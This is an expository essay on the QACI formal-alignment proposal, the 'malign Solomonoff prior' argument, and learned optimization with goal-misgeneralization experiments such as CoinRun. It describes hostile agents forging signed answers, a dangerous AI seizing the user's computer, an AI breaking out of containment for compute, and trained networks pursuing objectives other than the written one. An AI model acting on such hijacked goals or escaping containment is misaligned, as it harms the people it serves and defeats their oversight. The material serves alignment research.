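Before anyone starts the AI, a program generates a very large random file, perhaps a gigabyte long, on the user's computer. Leake and Persson call this file the question. The user looks at it straight away. If it looks random, as it almost certainly will, she doesn't have to do anything. If it held a readable message, she would work on it for about a week and then save a reply, called the answer. The AI's goal refers to the answer she would have saved if the file had instead contained a message like "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the file's length.

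The user has to know the plan in advance, or she would not recognise such a message as a request. The file only locates one week of her life, and the AI doesn't learn about her from it. To work out what she would have answered, the AI can use any evidence it can get, including conversations with her or a scan of her brain.

A simpler design would let the AI question the user while it runs. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* rejects this because the AI could manipulate the user or her screen to get whichever answer was easiest to satisfy. Like PreDCA, QACI relies on the past instead, and the week is already over when the AI starts. This also fixes the user's values at that date, but Leake expects a reasonable user to answer with a plan that lets people keep reflecting on their values.

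### Files and diamonds

A reader of Leake's essay on formal goals suggested trying QACI on an easier problem first, such as making as many diamonds as possible. A member of Orthogonal replied that maximizing diamonds is harder than alignment. The goal would have to define diamonds in terms of physics, and like the caloric goal, it could lose its meaning if the AI revised its physics. A string of bits already has an exact definition, and it is the same string whether a computer stores it as electric charge or as magnetism. The chance of an accidental copy can also be calculated. A given string of *n* random bits turns up in any one place with probability 1 in 2^n, and a gigabyte has about eight billion bits.

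QACI also has to specify when a piece of matter holds the file. To do this, it considers every program that could read bits out of a universe and gives more weight to the simple and fast ones. The formula does not mention people, brains or values, so the goal depends on whoever or whatever would have written the answer. Orthogonal accepts that if the user wanted diamonds, a successful QACI would produce diamonds.

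### Universes and their weights

The formula covers every universe that a computer could simulate. Each begins with an initial state α, which includes the rules by which the universe develops, and passes through later world-states, each written ω. A universe may run for ever, so later states must count for less to keep the total weight finite. The weight of step *i*, written w(i), shrinks in proportion to 1/(i + 1)², so the state after 100 steps has about a ten-thousandth of the weight of the first. Halving the weight at every step would also keep the total finite, but it would leave that state with only about 10^−30 of the first state's weight, and Leake treats such exponentially small weights as equivalent to not existing. The formula assumes a quantum computer, because an ordinary one might need exponentially many steps to simulate a universe like ours.

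Leake and Persson then define how much one state belongs to another's future:

F(ω₁, ω₂) = c × Σ w(i) × w(j) × s(i, ω₁) × s(i + j, ω₂), summed over all step counts *i* and *j*

The term s(i, ω₁) is the probability that the universe is in state ω₁ after *i* steps from the initial state α, and *c* is the constant that makes the weights of all the futures of α add up to 1.

The definition requires both states to arise from α, with ω₂ no earlier than ω₁, but it does not require ω₁ to have led to ω₂. So if a coin lands heads in one branch of a quantum universe and tails in another, later states of the tails branch count as part of the heads branch's future. Leake does not claim much confidence in the physics part of the construction and has asked people who know more physics for help.

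### Finding the file and replacing it

Let *b* be a file of *n* bits. Searching a world-state for it takes two programs. The first, *f*, splits the state ω into the file and everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ, so that f(ω) = (b, τ). The second, *g*, rebuilds the state from τ and either *b* or a replacement *b′* of the same length.

A working pair of programs gives a location, γ, a function from files to world-states. The actual state is γ(*b*), and γ(*b′*) = *g*(*b′*, τ) is the state in which *b′* has replaced *b*. The pair works only if *f* can recover every possible replacement from the resulting state and leave the same τ.

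The location function, Loc, gives each location a weight:

Loc(γ) = Σ K(f, g | ξ) × δ(ω) × 2^(−n) × S(ω, γ(b′)) ÷ [R(g) + R(f)], summed over all *f*, *g* and ω that give γ, and all replacements *b′*

K(f, g | ξ) is a simplicity weight that is larger when *f* and *g* are short programs, given background information ξ that different searches share. For example, ξ might describe how physics encodes the memory of a particular laptop, so each search would need to add only a date and a range of memory addresses. A program could also produce the file by transforming unrelated data, but it would need about a gigabyte of instructions, so it would have almost no weight.

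δ(ω) (delta) is the weight of ω within the region being searched, such as the futures of some earlier state. For each pair of programs, only the states with the highest δ count. Since earlier states tend to weigh more, this is meant to pick out the file's first appearance, so that nobody can capture the search by making copies later.

The factor 2^(−n) turns the sum over replacements into an average. S measures how much past two states share:

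S(ω, ω′) = Σ F(α, ω₁) × F(ω₁, ω) × F(ω₁, ω′), summed over all states ω₁

It is large when both states have high weight in the futures of the same earlier states, so it favours replacements that leave history mostly undisturbed. Finally, R(f) and R(g) are the numbers of steps the programs take to run, so slow ways of reading the file count for less. The weights of all the locations usually add up to far less than 1, and their total measures how strongly the file is present in the region.

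### A three-bit example

Suppose the file is 101, and the universe contains a laptop whose memory holds 101 and a row of three street lamps that happen to be on, off and on. The numbers in the following comparison of the two locations are invented.

| | Laptop memory | Street lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity of the programs, K | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Weight of the world-state, δ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shared past, averaged over the eight possible files | 0.8 | 0.4 |
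| Running time, R(g) + R(f) | 20 | 40 |
| Weight of the location | 0.00016 | 0.00002 |

The laptop gets eight times the weight of the lamps, or eight ninths of the total. Suppose we replace 101 with 010, which the user knows as a code for "score the actions". If we replace it in the laptop, she reads 010 and gets to work. If we replace it in the lamps, they are off, on and off, but the laptop still holds 101, so she does nothing.

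The lamps are a serious alternative match only because a three-bit file appears by chance in one place out of eight. With a one-gigabyte file, accidental matches practically disappear. The remaining alternatives are odd ways of reading or changing the real file, other copies of it, and deliberate forgeries.

### Signed answers

The answer is harder to locate than the question, because nobody knows its contents in advance. If any text could count, the search would favour whichever text was easiest to find. One reader of the formula couldn't see why it used cryptographic signatures, and this is the reason. A long signature makes an answer so distinctive that it is unlikely to appear anywhere by accident:

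Sign(π, q′) = H(π ∥ q′) ∥ π

π (pi) is the text of the answer, *q′* is the replacement question, and ∥ joins two strings end to end. H is a hash function, which turns any input into a code of fixed length, in this case 2^31 bits or about 268 megabytes. The text and its signature together are as long as the question file.

Let γ_q be a location of the question *q*. The query function then gives each possible answer a weight:

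Q(q′)(π) = the total weight, by Loc, of all locations of Sign(π, q′) in the futures of γ_q(q′)

The procedure replaces the question with *q′* and then measures how easily each signed answer can be found afterwards. This produces a weighted list of answers, so later steps can skip those that make no sense. The signature also makes up for some of the looseness in F. The search includes branches in which the user never saw *q′*, but an answer written in one of them would normally have the wrong signature.

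The hash must require more computation than the AI can do by any method, but people must be able to compute it outside the AI. It must also take longer to compute than *f* and *g* can run. Leake and Persson suggest a hash that needs a quantum computer, with the AI confined to ordinary computers, but they don't name a suitable function. The formula also doesn't yet express the condition that the AI can't compute the hash.

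### From answers to a score

The first query contains a request to score actions. The user must answer with an expression in an agreed formal language. The formula ignores any answer that does not evaluate to a scoring function *u*, which gives every action *a* open to the AI a number between 0 and 1.

Two more large files, which Leake and Persson call observations μ₁ and μ₂ (mu), help to identify our universe. They might contain a copy of Wikipedia, a language model, the AI's code and a full explanation of the plan. The user's team would make μ₁ before the question, and μ₂ after the question but before starting the AI. The formula searches for the question and both observations. To place the user's week before the AI, it requires the state containing μ₂ to lie in the future of the state containing the question more than the reverse. Leake considered letting ξ use information from the observations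 but decided not to, because the programs could then return the observations as constants without finding them in the world.

If the scoring functions are averaged, the score of an action is:

Score(a) = Σ P(α) × K(ξ) × L(μ₁) × L(μ₂) × L(q) × N(u) × u(a), summed over all universes, background information, locations and scoring functions

P(α) is the weight of a universe's initial state, and each L is the weight Loc gives to a location of that file. N(u) is the weight of *u* among the user's answers, rescaled so that the weights for each location of the question add up to 1. The AI returns the action it expects to score highest, and its operators carry it out.

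Leake and Persson rescale the weights so that a long and complicated reflection doesn't count for less just because its outcome is hard to find. But rescaling also amplifies noise. At the street lamps, the user never answers the question. Stray patterns that happen to fit a signed answer have tiny weights, and rescaling raises their total to 1. Suppose the real answer gives 0.9 to publishing some advice and 0.2 to doing nothing, while the noise gives 0.1 and 0.8. With eight ninths of the weight on the laptop, publishing scores 0.81 and doing nothing scores 0.27. If the lamps had eight ninths instead, doing nothing would score 0.73 and publishing 0.19.

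Leake calls this a naive mislocation and hopes that the correct locations will outweigh the random ones. An earlier version of the scheme, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, warned that noise might drown out the useful signal completely. It suggested having the user compare pairs of actions in both orders and counting a preference only if it stayed the same, to cancel some of the noise. Nobody has calculated how large the noise would be.

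### Scoring actions instead of worlds

In earlier versions, the user had to return a utility function over worlds. The present version scores only the AI's outputs. The AI produces a single output, such as a command for a computer to run, and then halts. Leake and Persson saw no benefit in asking for a full utility function, because it would not make the AI's guesses any easier.

Leake's dialogue gives another reason. The scoring program is fixed and takes no input, so nothing the AI does can change the true scores. The AI also doesn't need to care about the world around it. It only has to find a high-scoring answer to a mathematical problem, and Leake thinks such an AI would be narrower and easier to build.

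An AI that cares only about solving a problem has no reason to avoid damaging the world along the way, for example by breaking out of its computer to get more processing power. Leake therefore requires strong containment, which the formula can't provide, so that the chosen output is the AI's only useful way of affecting anything.

According to a member of Orthogonal, scoring actions should also let a weaker system choose a modest output, such as a textbook or readable advice on ending the danger from AI. But Leake expects that the single action will almost certainly build and launch a better AI. One reader objected that the many constraints would probably make the system useless until it was strongly superintelligent. He preferred a design that people could gradually make more capable, until it was just capable enough. Advice in plain language would bring the system closer to that design,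 but the AI would still have to guess which advice would score well after a reflection far longer than a week.

### Weeks that lead to further weeks

The user can extend her reflection by returning an expression that contains another query. Suppose that after her first week she has some promising notes but no scoring function. She can answer:

Q("These are my notes from the first week: …")

The answer is then whatever she would have returned if the file had contained those notes. If that is another query, the process continues until some week ends with a finished scoring function. Every query replays the same week from the same starting point with a different file. She doesn't age from one run to the next, and she knows nothing about the other runs except what is in the notes.

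Because nobody has to compute these expressions when she writes them, she can also use them to learn mathematical facts. If she wants to know whether a program ever stops, she returns a query whose text is defined as "yes" if the program stops and "no" if it doesn't. In the next run she opens the file and reads the correct answer. Leake describes this as giving the user a mathematical oracle.

A user who found a readable message would realise that she was probably part of a hypothetical calculation, and might panic. Leake thinks that people who understand the idea well enough would carry on sensibly, and claims to be one of them. A simulation detailed enough to predict the user might also be conscious. One reader asked what would happen to millions of simulated users afterwards, and Leake replied that the AI could store them, or recompute them later since the process is deterministic.

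### Definite counterfactuals and correct ones

Another reader pointed out that if the scheme's counterfactuals were strange, its results would probably be strange too, because the goal depends on a long series of them. Leake answered that the counterfactuals may be wrong but are not undefined. That is a fair reply to the charge of vagueness, because once the placeholders have definitions, Loc specifies exactly what it means to replace a file.

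It may not settle on the right thing, because *f* and *g* can divide a state in many ways. Suppose the computer makes an automatic backup of the question file. If the programs treat the backup as part of "everything else", the user will find a message in one copy and random data in the other, and may conclude that her computer has malfunctioned. The shared-past term, S, is supposed to give such locations less weight, because ordinary history would seldom produce two copies that disagree.

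Random data helps with this. *QACI: the problem of blob location* notes that if a quantum process generates the question, replacing it might only require finding another branch of the universe where the process gave a different string. The user's past would be the same in both branches, and all copies of the file would match. Replacing something more predictable, such as the AI's code, would require a world with a different history.

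The reader who raised the objection wanted the AI to remain uncertain about counterfactuals and to reason about them as people would want. Leake doubted that this reasoning needed human intentions and thought accuracy would be enough. But accuracy is measured against the formula, so it would not help if the formula described the wrong event.

### Errors over many runs

A long chain of weeks has many chances to fail. A traffic accident might end one run without an answer. In another, a cup dropped on the keyboard might enter nonsense that happens to be valid mathematics. If each run had a 1% chance of failing, a chain of 100 would succeed only about 37% of the time.

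The user can remedy this by sending each question to several runs with slight variations, and having later runs compare the results and ignore missing or garbled ones. If each step used three runs that failed independently, and only one had to succeed, the chain of 100 steps would succeed about 99.99% of the time. Leake has suggested using as many as a thousand runs. The formula also passes the question's location to each new query, because mistakes would accumulate if every query had to locate the question again.

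Redundancy gives little protection against mistakes that all the runs share. The same person starts every week in the same mood and with the same blind spots, so a bad idea that persuades her in one run will probably persuade her in others. Leake's only answer to the possibility of a seductive idea spreading through the network of runs was that it seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising. Another reader questioned whether the person would ever solve the problem by passing notes to herself, though a gigabyte can hold a great many notes.

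### Hostile answers

The more serious mislocations are deliberate. An AI that existed after the user's week might fill as much of the universe as it could with forged questions and signed answers, so that the search found those instead of hers. The preference for the first appearance of a file, the computationally demanding signature, and the requirement that the question come before μ₂ all defend against this.

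They are less convincing against a forger elsewhere. A distant civilisation with enough computing power might generate every possible file, or use the branches of a quantum universe to do so, and surround each one with a fake user. Leake lists this as an open problem. One idea is to replace the averaging of scoring functions with a bargaining rule called Rose, which its inventor designed to resist threats, so that hostile functions would have less influence. Leake and Persson describe this idea as tentative. The risk is one case of a wider argument about hostile hypotheses, which applies to any goal that covers all computable universes.

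An attack could also come from inside the user's week. Changing the file changes what happens afterwards, and in some runs someone nearby might finish building a dangerous AI. If that AI discovered that it was in a hypothetical week whose answer mattered, it could take over the user's computer and submit its own scoring function. If the chance of this were one in a million per run, independently each time, there would be about a 63% chance of it happening at least once in a million runs. Leake could only hope that it never happened, and admitted that such an AI could probably also defeat a thousand runs checking one another. Choosing a week well before anyone could build dangerous AI would reduce the risk, but the formula cannot ensure that the week is early enough.

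### The missing machine

In the mathematics, the AI is a program that takes a scoring function and returns an action. No such program exists for a function like this one, and readers repeatedly called this the plan's most obvious gap. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledges that nobody can compute the score exactly. It suggests that something like logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, might approximate it. As with Christiano's construction, the AI would have to rely on educated guesses, and being able to guess the score would not make the AI try to maximise it.

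Leake gives the usual reply that whoever builds such a machine will still need a goal for it. One critic answered that by then, research on correctable AI would probably have produced better options. Another reader accepted that nobody can yet train an AI to have an arbitrary goal, but still thought a formula that would lead to a good future if followed would be real progress. Leake has published little about how to build the machine, out of concern that others would use the ideas to make dangerous AI.

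When Orthogonal launched in 2023, it described QACI as its foremost agenda and expected significant progress within "months to years". No public record of work on the scheme from 2025 or 2026 is easy to find. In March 2026, Leake's forum profile still gave the title of co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, though the text may be old. The lack of new posts doesn't prove that the work has ended, because by 2024 Leake had unlisted some posts over worries that people were careless with dangerous ideas.

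## The prior over possible worlds and how it could be manipulated

QACI's score is a weighted sum over every universe that a computer could simulate, and Leake and Persson had to choose the weights. Any formal goal about the real world needs such weights, because a mathematical formula can't refer to "here". A formula can include a copy of Wikipedia to identify our world, but many possible universes contain that copy. One is ours. Another matches ours until next Tuesday, when the laws of physics change. In a third, someone is simulating our universe on an enormous computer and can edit the simulation at will. As long as these universes agree on everything anyone has observed, an agent can only distinguish them by its prior, the weights it gives to hypotheses before seeing evidence.

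The prior is part of a formal goal's definition, so if it puts most of the weight on the wrong universe, an AI that computed the goal perfectly would take its instructions from that universe. In everyday statistics, a poor prior often does limited harm because new evidence gradually outweighs it.

### The Solomonoff prior

The usual candidate is a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every program in some chosen language as a hypothesis about where the data come from, and gives a program of *k* bits a weight of 2^(−k), so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight of a string of bits *x* is then:

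M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

Suppose the data so far are 0101, and only two programs matter. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 14-bit program prints 0101 and then only ones. The shorter program has 2^4 = 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/17, about 94%. If the next bit is 1, the shorter program is ruled out.

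If a program generates the data, this method's total error has a limit, which grows with the length of the shortest such program. But no computer can calculate M exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will ever print anything more.

Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Translating programs from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language matters less for prediction as data accumulate. But that number can be large, and a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^100. There is no known guarantee that the choice also matters less over time for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that uses such a prior to choose actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes cases in which an unlucky or hostile choice of language makes AIXI misbehave drastically.

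### Agents inside a short program

Christiano argued in 2016 that the Solomonoff prior may be "malign", meaning that agents with their own aims could control some of its predictions. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), filled in the argument, which needs four premises:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes.
2. Agents with aims evolve in some of those universes.
3. These agents can work out where someone else is using the prior to make an important decision.
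4. They can control their program's output well enough to change the prediction at that point.

Xu supports the first premise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules. He estimates that the rules, a starting pattern on an 8-by-8 grid and an instruction to read one cell at intervals take perhaps 16 bytes altogether, and thinks 10 to 1,000 bytes is a reasonable range for a universe with intelligent life. The starting pattern is a guess, since nobody has shown that such a small one would lead to intelligent life. The prior doesn't penalize running time, so the program can run long enough for intelligent life to evolve, provided the waiting time is easy to write down. Evolution is a simple process that probably occurs in many universes, and agents that want resources tend to spread.

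The last two premises depend on how a simulated universe produces output. A program might simulate our universe and print 1 or 0 every hour depending on whether there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. People who knew this could make it print any message by moving the iron. Likewise, agents in a simple universe could guess which places a short program would read, and take control of them. They could then correctly output the data that someone in our world is trying to predict, until a decision came up that they wanted to influence.

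A program that predicts well and then cheats need not be longer than one that just predicts well, because the cheating doesn't have to be written into it. The agents arise from the rules of their universe and decide on their own to cheat.

An honest program has to simulate our universe and pick out a particular camera or laptop, which may take many bits. Agents who want a program to read their message can put it somewhere easy to find. They can also ignore almost every place where their predictions would make no difference. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a language that favours them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases would multiply their influence there by a factor of a billion to a trillion, which is equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

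### Twenty bits

If an honest program and a hostile one both fit all the data so far, and the hostile one is 20 bits shorter, it has 2^20, or 1,048,576, times the weight of the honest one.

| Length of the hostile program | Honest program's share of their combined weight |
|---|---|
| 20 bits longer than the honest one | 99.9999% |
| The same | 50% |
| 3 bits shorter | 11% |
| 20 bits shorter | 0.0001% |

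In QACI, the honest program might lead to the real user's answer, which gives a score of 0.9 to publishing some advice and 0 to running a strange piece of software. The hostile program might lead to a forged answer that gives 0 to the advice and 1 to the software. If the hostile program has a 20-bit advantage, the advice scores less than one in a million overall and the software scores almost 1, so the AI runs the software.

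Twenty bits is two and a half bytes, while Xu's range for the hostile universe is nearly 1,000 bytes wide, and no one has a precise figure for the honest program either. The estimates are far too rough to show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

### Whether the agents could find their target

One critic doubted the third premise because the agents live in computable universes and so can't simulate anyone who uses the prior, which is not computable. They might simulate someone who uses a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate whole galaxies before anyone in it can send a message is very slow. The agents could therefore influence only the exact prior, and they couldn't work out how to do so by studying the approximations. A defender replied that rough knowledge is often enough, just as an expert on a panel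 of ten advisers can guess how a government will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government.

The critic's point is a good reason not to worry about predictors that people might actually build, but it is less reassuring about a formal goal. Nobody has to run the prior in a formula, so the formula's author can specify the exact, uncomputable prior, with no preference for speed. The agents would have to make educated guesses about it, but so would the AI pursuing the goal.

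Michael Cohen raised a different problem in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* and the discussion below it. In that discussion, Christiano had retold the argument as a story about a civilisation whose physics turns out to be a Turing machine with just 22 states. Its members take this as a clue that they may exist only inside someone else's prior, and set aside a small part of their resources to influence whoever is using it. Cohen answered that they can never discover which part of their world the program prints, however long they study physics, because the printing rule doesn't affect anything they can observe. In his example there are 3^80 equally likely rules, so guessing the right one would carry a penalty of about 127 bits, however clever they were.

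Christiano replied that most of those rules print rubbish, so the agents can ignore them. The honest program also needs an unusual rule that happens to read a particular camera on Earth. He thought far more rules would pick up a deliberate beacon, such as a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter, and the agents could build many beacons at once. The dispute depends on how many rules pick up beacons rather than cameras, which nobody has counted.

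The agents might also interfere with one another if civilisations with different aims pushed the same prediction in opposite directions. Xu answers that one especially simple universe could have most of the weight in the prior. If not, a hundred equal rivals could each choose to try with a probability of 1%, and each would get a hundredth of the gains on average.

### Whether a sound reasoner should believe them

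Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument because he considered the Solomonoff prior a sound way to reason. He held that if the prior gives significant weight to the possibility that someone is simulating us and may interfere, we should too, and that this doesn't mean anyone has attacked the prior.

Vanessa Kosoy's review of Xu's post answers this view with a story. A being wakes with no memories inside a chalk circle, surrounded by wizards who say they have summoned a godlike intelligence to save their world. The being wonders why it is the saviour and not a milkmaid in a nearby village. The laws of that world don't explain this, but a simulation would, because anyone hoping to influence the saviour's decisions would simulate the saviour. The being concludes that it is in a simulation and sets out to please the simulators. A milkmaid in the same world would have much less reason to think she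 was in a simulation. So an AI could believe in the simulators because of its unusual position, even though its users have good reason not to.

In April 2025, Wyeth partly conceded in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, after conversations with Kosoy and others, especially Sam Eisenstat. He was persuaded because Solomonoff's method has no built-in assumption that a computer is running it. Before it receives any data, the method does not favor data from a robot's camera over data from the inside of a star. It has to use bits to learn that it is attached to a decision-maker, which people take for granted. The hostile hypothesis may get this information with few bits, since simulators would have no reason to simulate the inside of a star.

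Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work. The hostile universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, contain enough computing power for many simulations, and have inhabitants who care a great deal about other universes. It also loses weight in the prior each time an important decision passes without interference. Wei Dai suggested that simulators could avoid this loss by stopping each simulation after interfering and starting a new one from an untouched copy. Wyeth now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

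David Matolcsi thinks the Solomonoff prior is a distraction. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, he imagines humanity consulting an honest, superintelligent Oracle about a dispute with aliens. People ask whether their president would approve of the outcome ten years after going to war, and ten years after giving in. By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war. But the Oracle reasons that simulations of such a moment probably outnumber real ones, and that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' and would reward surrender by showing it a satisfied president. It therefore predicts that surrender will please the president, and in the real world humanity gives up territory unnecessarily.

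Matolcsi blames the question more than the Oracle, because people asked for probabilities when they cared about expected value. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated crises for each real one, but the real decision affects a million times as much as each simulated one. A simulation is then 1,000 times as likely as reality, but the real decision has 1,000 times as much at stake as all the simulated ones combined. An agent that already has the right values can therefore believe it is probably in a simulation and still act as though it is not.

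This remedy is hard to use in a formal goal that relies on the prior to find the values. Christiano makes a similar point in a comment on Xu's post. He says that an agent with a utility function can weigh hypotheses by how much its choices matter in them, but if it uses Solomonoff's method to get that utility function, for example by learning what a particular human wants, the attack becomes possible again. QACI gives the AI no utility function over worlds. Leake and Persson considered whether having one would let the AI discount simulations in which it could affect very little, but they couldn't see how it would, or whether the discounting would help.

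### A formula with someone else's values

If the argument holds, the search for the user's answer could return a forgery from another universe even if every symbol in QACI had its intended meaning. This would be a failure of outer alignment, because a machine that pursued the formula perfectly would act on values the forgers chose.

Greater intelligence would make this problem worse, which is the opposite of eventual alignment. An AI too weak to reason about other universes might never notice the forged answer and might guess the user's real one instead, but a more capable AI would find the forged answer. Kosoy considers it very dangerous to rely on an AI being too weak to work out what simulators want.

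John Wentworth, another reviewer of Xu's post, gave the best reason to think that the prior corrects itself. With enough data, Solomonoff's method predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so agents who distort their predictions eventually lose their influence. He noted that this guarantee fails when the world depends on the predictions. Christiano added that the agents could stay honest until a decision where feedback would come too late. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a predictor that must forecast what a person in a sealed room will write after a year's thought. That forecast can be checked when the year is over, but QACI requires predicting what someone would have written in a week that never happened, so no observation can ever expose a wrong answer.

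The argument applies to any goal that searches possible programs or universes for a person. In Christiano's 2012 definition, a hostile universe that reproduced the brain data could supply the model of the person. QACI is exposed in two places, because it assigns weights to both universes and ways of finding files in them. A goal about chess or a theorem is safe from this attack, because defining it doesn't require specifying which world is ours.

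### Proposed defences

QACI's signatures might not stop a deliberate forger. People have to be able to compute the hash, so a civilisation with better computers could compute it too. Leake has suggested replacing the hash with a formal requirement that the search programs be agents trying to find the file in the intended way. That would first require defining such agents. Leake also hopes the people inside the hypothetical weeks will devise a decision theory that deals with hostile civilisations. But if forged answers have nearly all the weight, whatever those people devise will have little influence.

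The hostile program relies on being able to run for a long time without losing weight in the prior, and a time penalty prevents this. QACI weights later states by the inverse square of the number of steps, so a forgery that took a million times as many steps to appear as the real file would have its weight divided by about a trillion, a loss of about 40 bits. That would more than cancel its 20-bit advantage in the example. But if the other universe produced the forgery in fewer steps than ours took to produce the real file, the same rule would favour the forger. Kosoy thinks that priors favouring fast programs are still open to attack, because any powerful reasoner has to prefer simple explanations.

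One commenter on Wyeth's post preferred a version of Solomonoff's method that limits the length and running time of programs, which makes it computable in principle and keeps a guarantee on total prediction error. Another objected that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe because it takes so much computation. The guarantee also covers only the total error, so a hostile program could make its errors only on the decisions that matter. Someone else suggested that an agent could refuse to be influenced, which would leave simulators with no reason to try. The objection was that an agent can't choose anything without beliefs, and hostile hypotheses look like ordinary beliefs to the agent that holds them.

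Kosoy's own defence is infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory behind PreDCA. Its hypotheses describe the whole universe and don't have to specify which part produces the AI's data, so the hostile program loses its main advantage in description length. Hostile hypotheses would remain, but a cautious AI could refuse to act unless the action was acceptable under every hypothesis with a reasonable share of the weight. Christiano pointed out that this works only if the honest hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the hostile ones, since otherwise its share falls below one in a billion and the AI would ignore it. He doubted that physicalism alone would bring it that close. Kosoy asked what the hostile hypothesis could still explain better than the honest one once both had only the laws of physics to account for. Kosoy also suspected, but had not proved, that an AI and a user who both reasoned this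 way would have to reach the same beliefs.

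## Getting a built system to pursue the goal as written

Even if Orthogonal found a defence against forged answers, so that its formula, prior included, scored actions exactly as people would want, someone would still have to build a machine that pursues the formula. The obvious way to try is to train a neural network on the formula's scores, since developers already use scores to train AI systems. This wouldn't work for QACI, because nobody can compute its scores. But the approach also has a deeper flaw, which would remain even if the formula were as simple as a points total in a game.

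### How a formula acts on a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment, a reward function scores what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After training, the network's actions depend only on its parameters and what it observes. Training does not copy the reward function into the network, so the function has influenced the network only through the scores it gave in the situations that came up.

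In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues write this as one search inside another, for the case where the network itself picks its behaviour by maximizing something:

θ* = the θ that maximizes E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = the π that maximizes E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π for its policy, meaning what it does in each situation. O_base is the objective the developers wrote, and O_mesa is the objective inside the network. The top line contains the network's policy but not its objective, so two networks with different objectives get the same score if they behave identically in training.

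Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward is for light. A network that values light and a network that values button presses will both press the button as often as they can. A person could work out from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp, but the training algorithm can't, because it compares only what the networks do. If the bulb later burns out, the network that values light may look for a new bulb while the other keeps pressing the button.

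Training is better at correcting beliefs than goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that performs well under many changes to its environment must have learned what causes what in that environment. The theorem takes the agent's goal as given. An agent with a false map of a maze walks into walls and loses reward, but an agent with the wrong goal loses nothing until it reaches a situation where pursuing the right goal would require a different action.

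### When the network is itself an optimizer

A trained network need not have a goal. Hubinger and colleagues compare many networks to a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. They argue that training on varied tasks favours networks that do their own searching, and give a simple model to explain why.

The model measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can apply P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs different behaviour. A network that can apply *x* bits of its own whenever it meets a situation costs f(x) bits of training to produce. The optimization available for each situation is then:

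(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and 500 bits of training will produce a network that can apply 10 bits of its own. With 10 kinds of situation, building the search makes things worse, since each kind gets 50 + 10 = 60 bits instead of 100. It helps when there are 1,000 kinds, because each then gets 10.5 bits instead of 1. A preference for short programs also favors search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space than a list of all the turns in one very long maze. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. But a machine meant to pursue a formula in the open world would face about as much variety as possible.

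Such a learned optimizer can earn high scores while pursuing a different objective from the written one. A cleaning robot might value the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It would clean floors well until it noticed that it could also vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. Another robot might want as little matter as possible to exist, and clean because it wrongly believes that the dirt it collects stops existing. It would stop cleaning once it understood physics better.

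Training may even favour such substitutes because they take less computation to use. Hubinger and colleagues point to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who care about food, pain and company. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later, while a child who cares about pain knows at once that it is bad. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect this analogy to survive close scrutiny.

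"Risks from Learned Optimization" also argues that when the training cases can't distinguish between many possible objectives, most learned optimizers that score well should have an objective other than the written one, because only one of the possible objectives is the written one. The paper contains no experiment, and it took the view in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous learned optimizers. Testing for them is difficult because there is no precise general definition of an optimizer and researchers can see little of what happens inside a network.

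### Coins, keys and a yellow gem

Later researchers looked for the predicted behaviour without examining what happens inside the system. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported the first experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use "goal misgeneralization" to describe an agent that keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of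 the training levels made the failure much less common.

In another game, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned points only for opening the chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the collected keys displayed in a corner of the screen. Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

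The CoinRun agent had two trained parts: a critic, which estimated how much reward was coming, and an actor, which chose the moves and learned from the critic's estimates. The critic gave its highest values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. The critic valued the spot just before the wall most, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had therefore learned to predict something other than the reward, and the actor was not pursuing what the critic valued.

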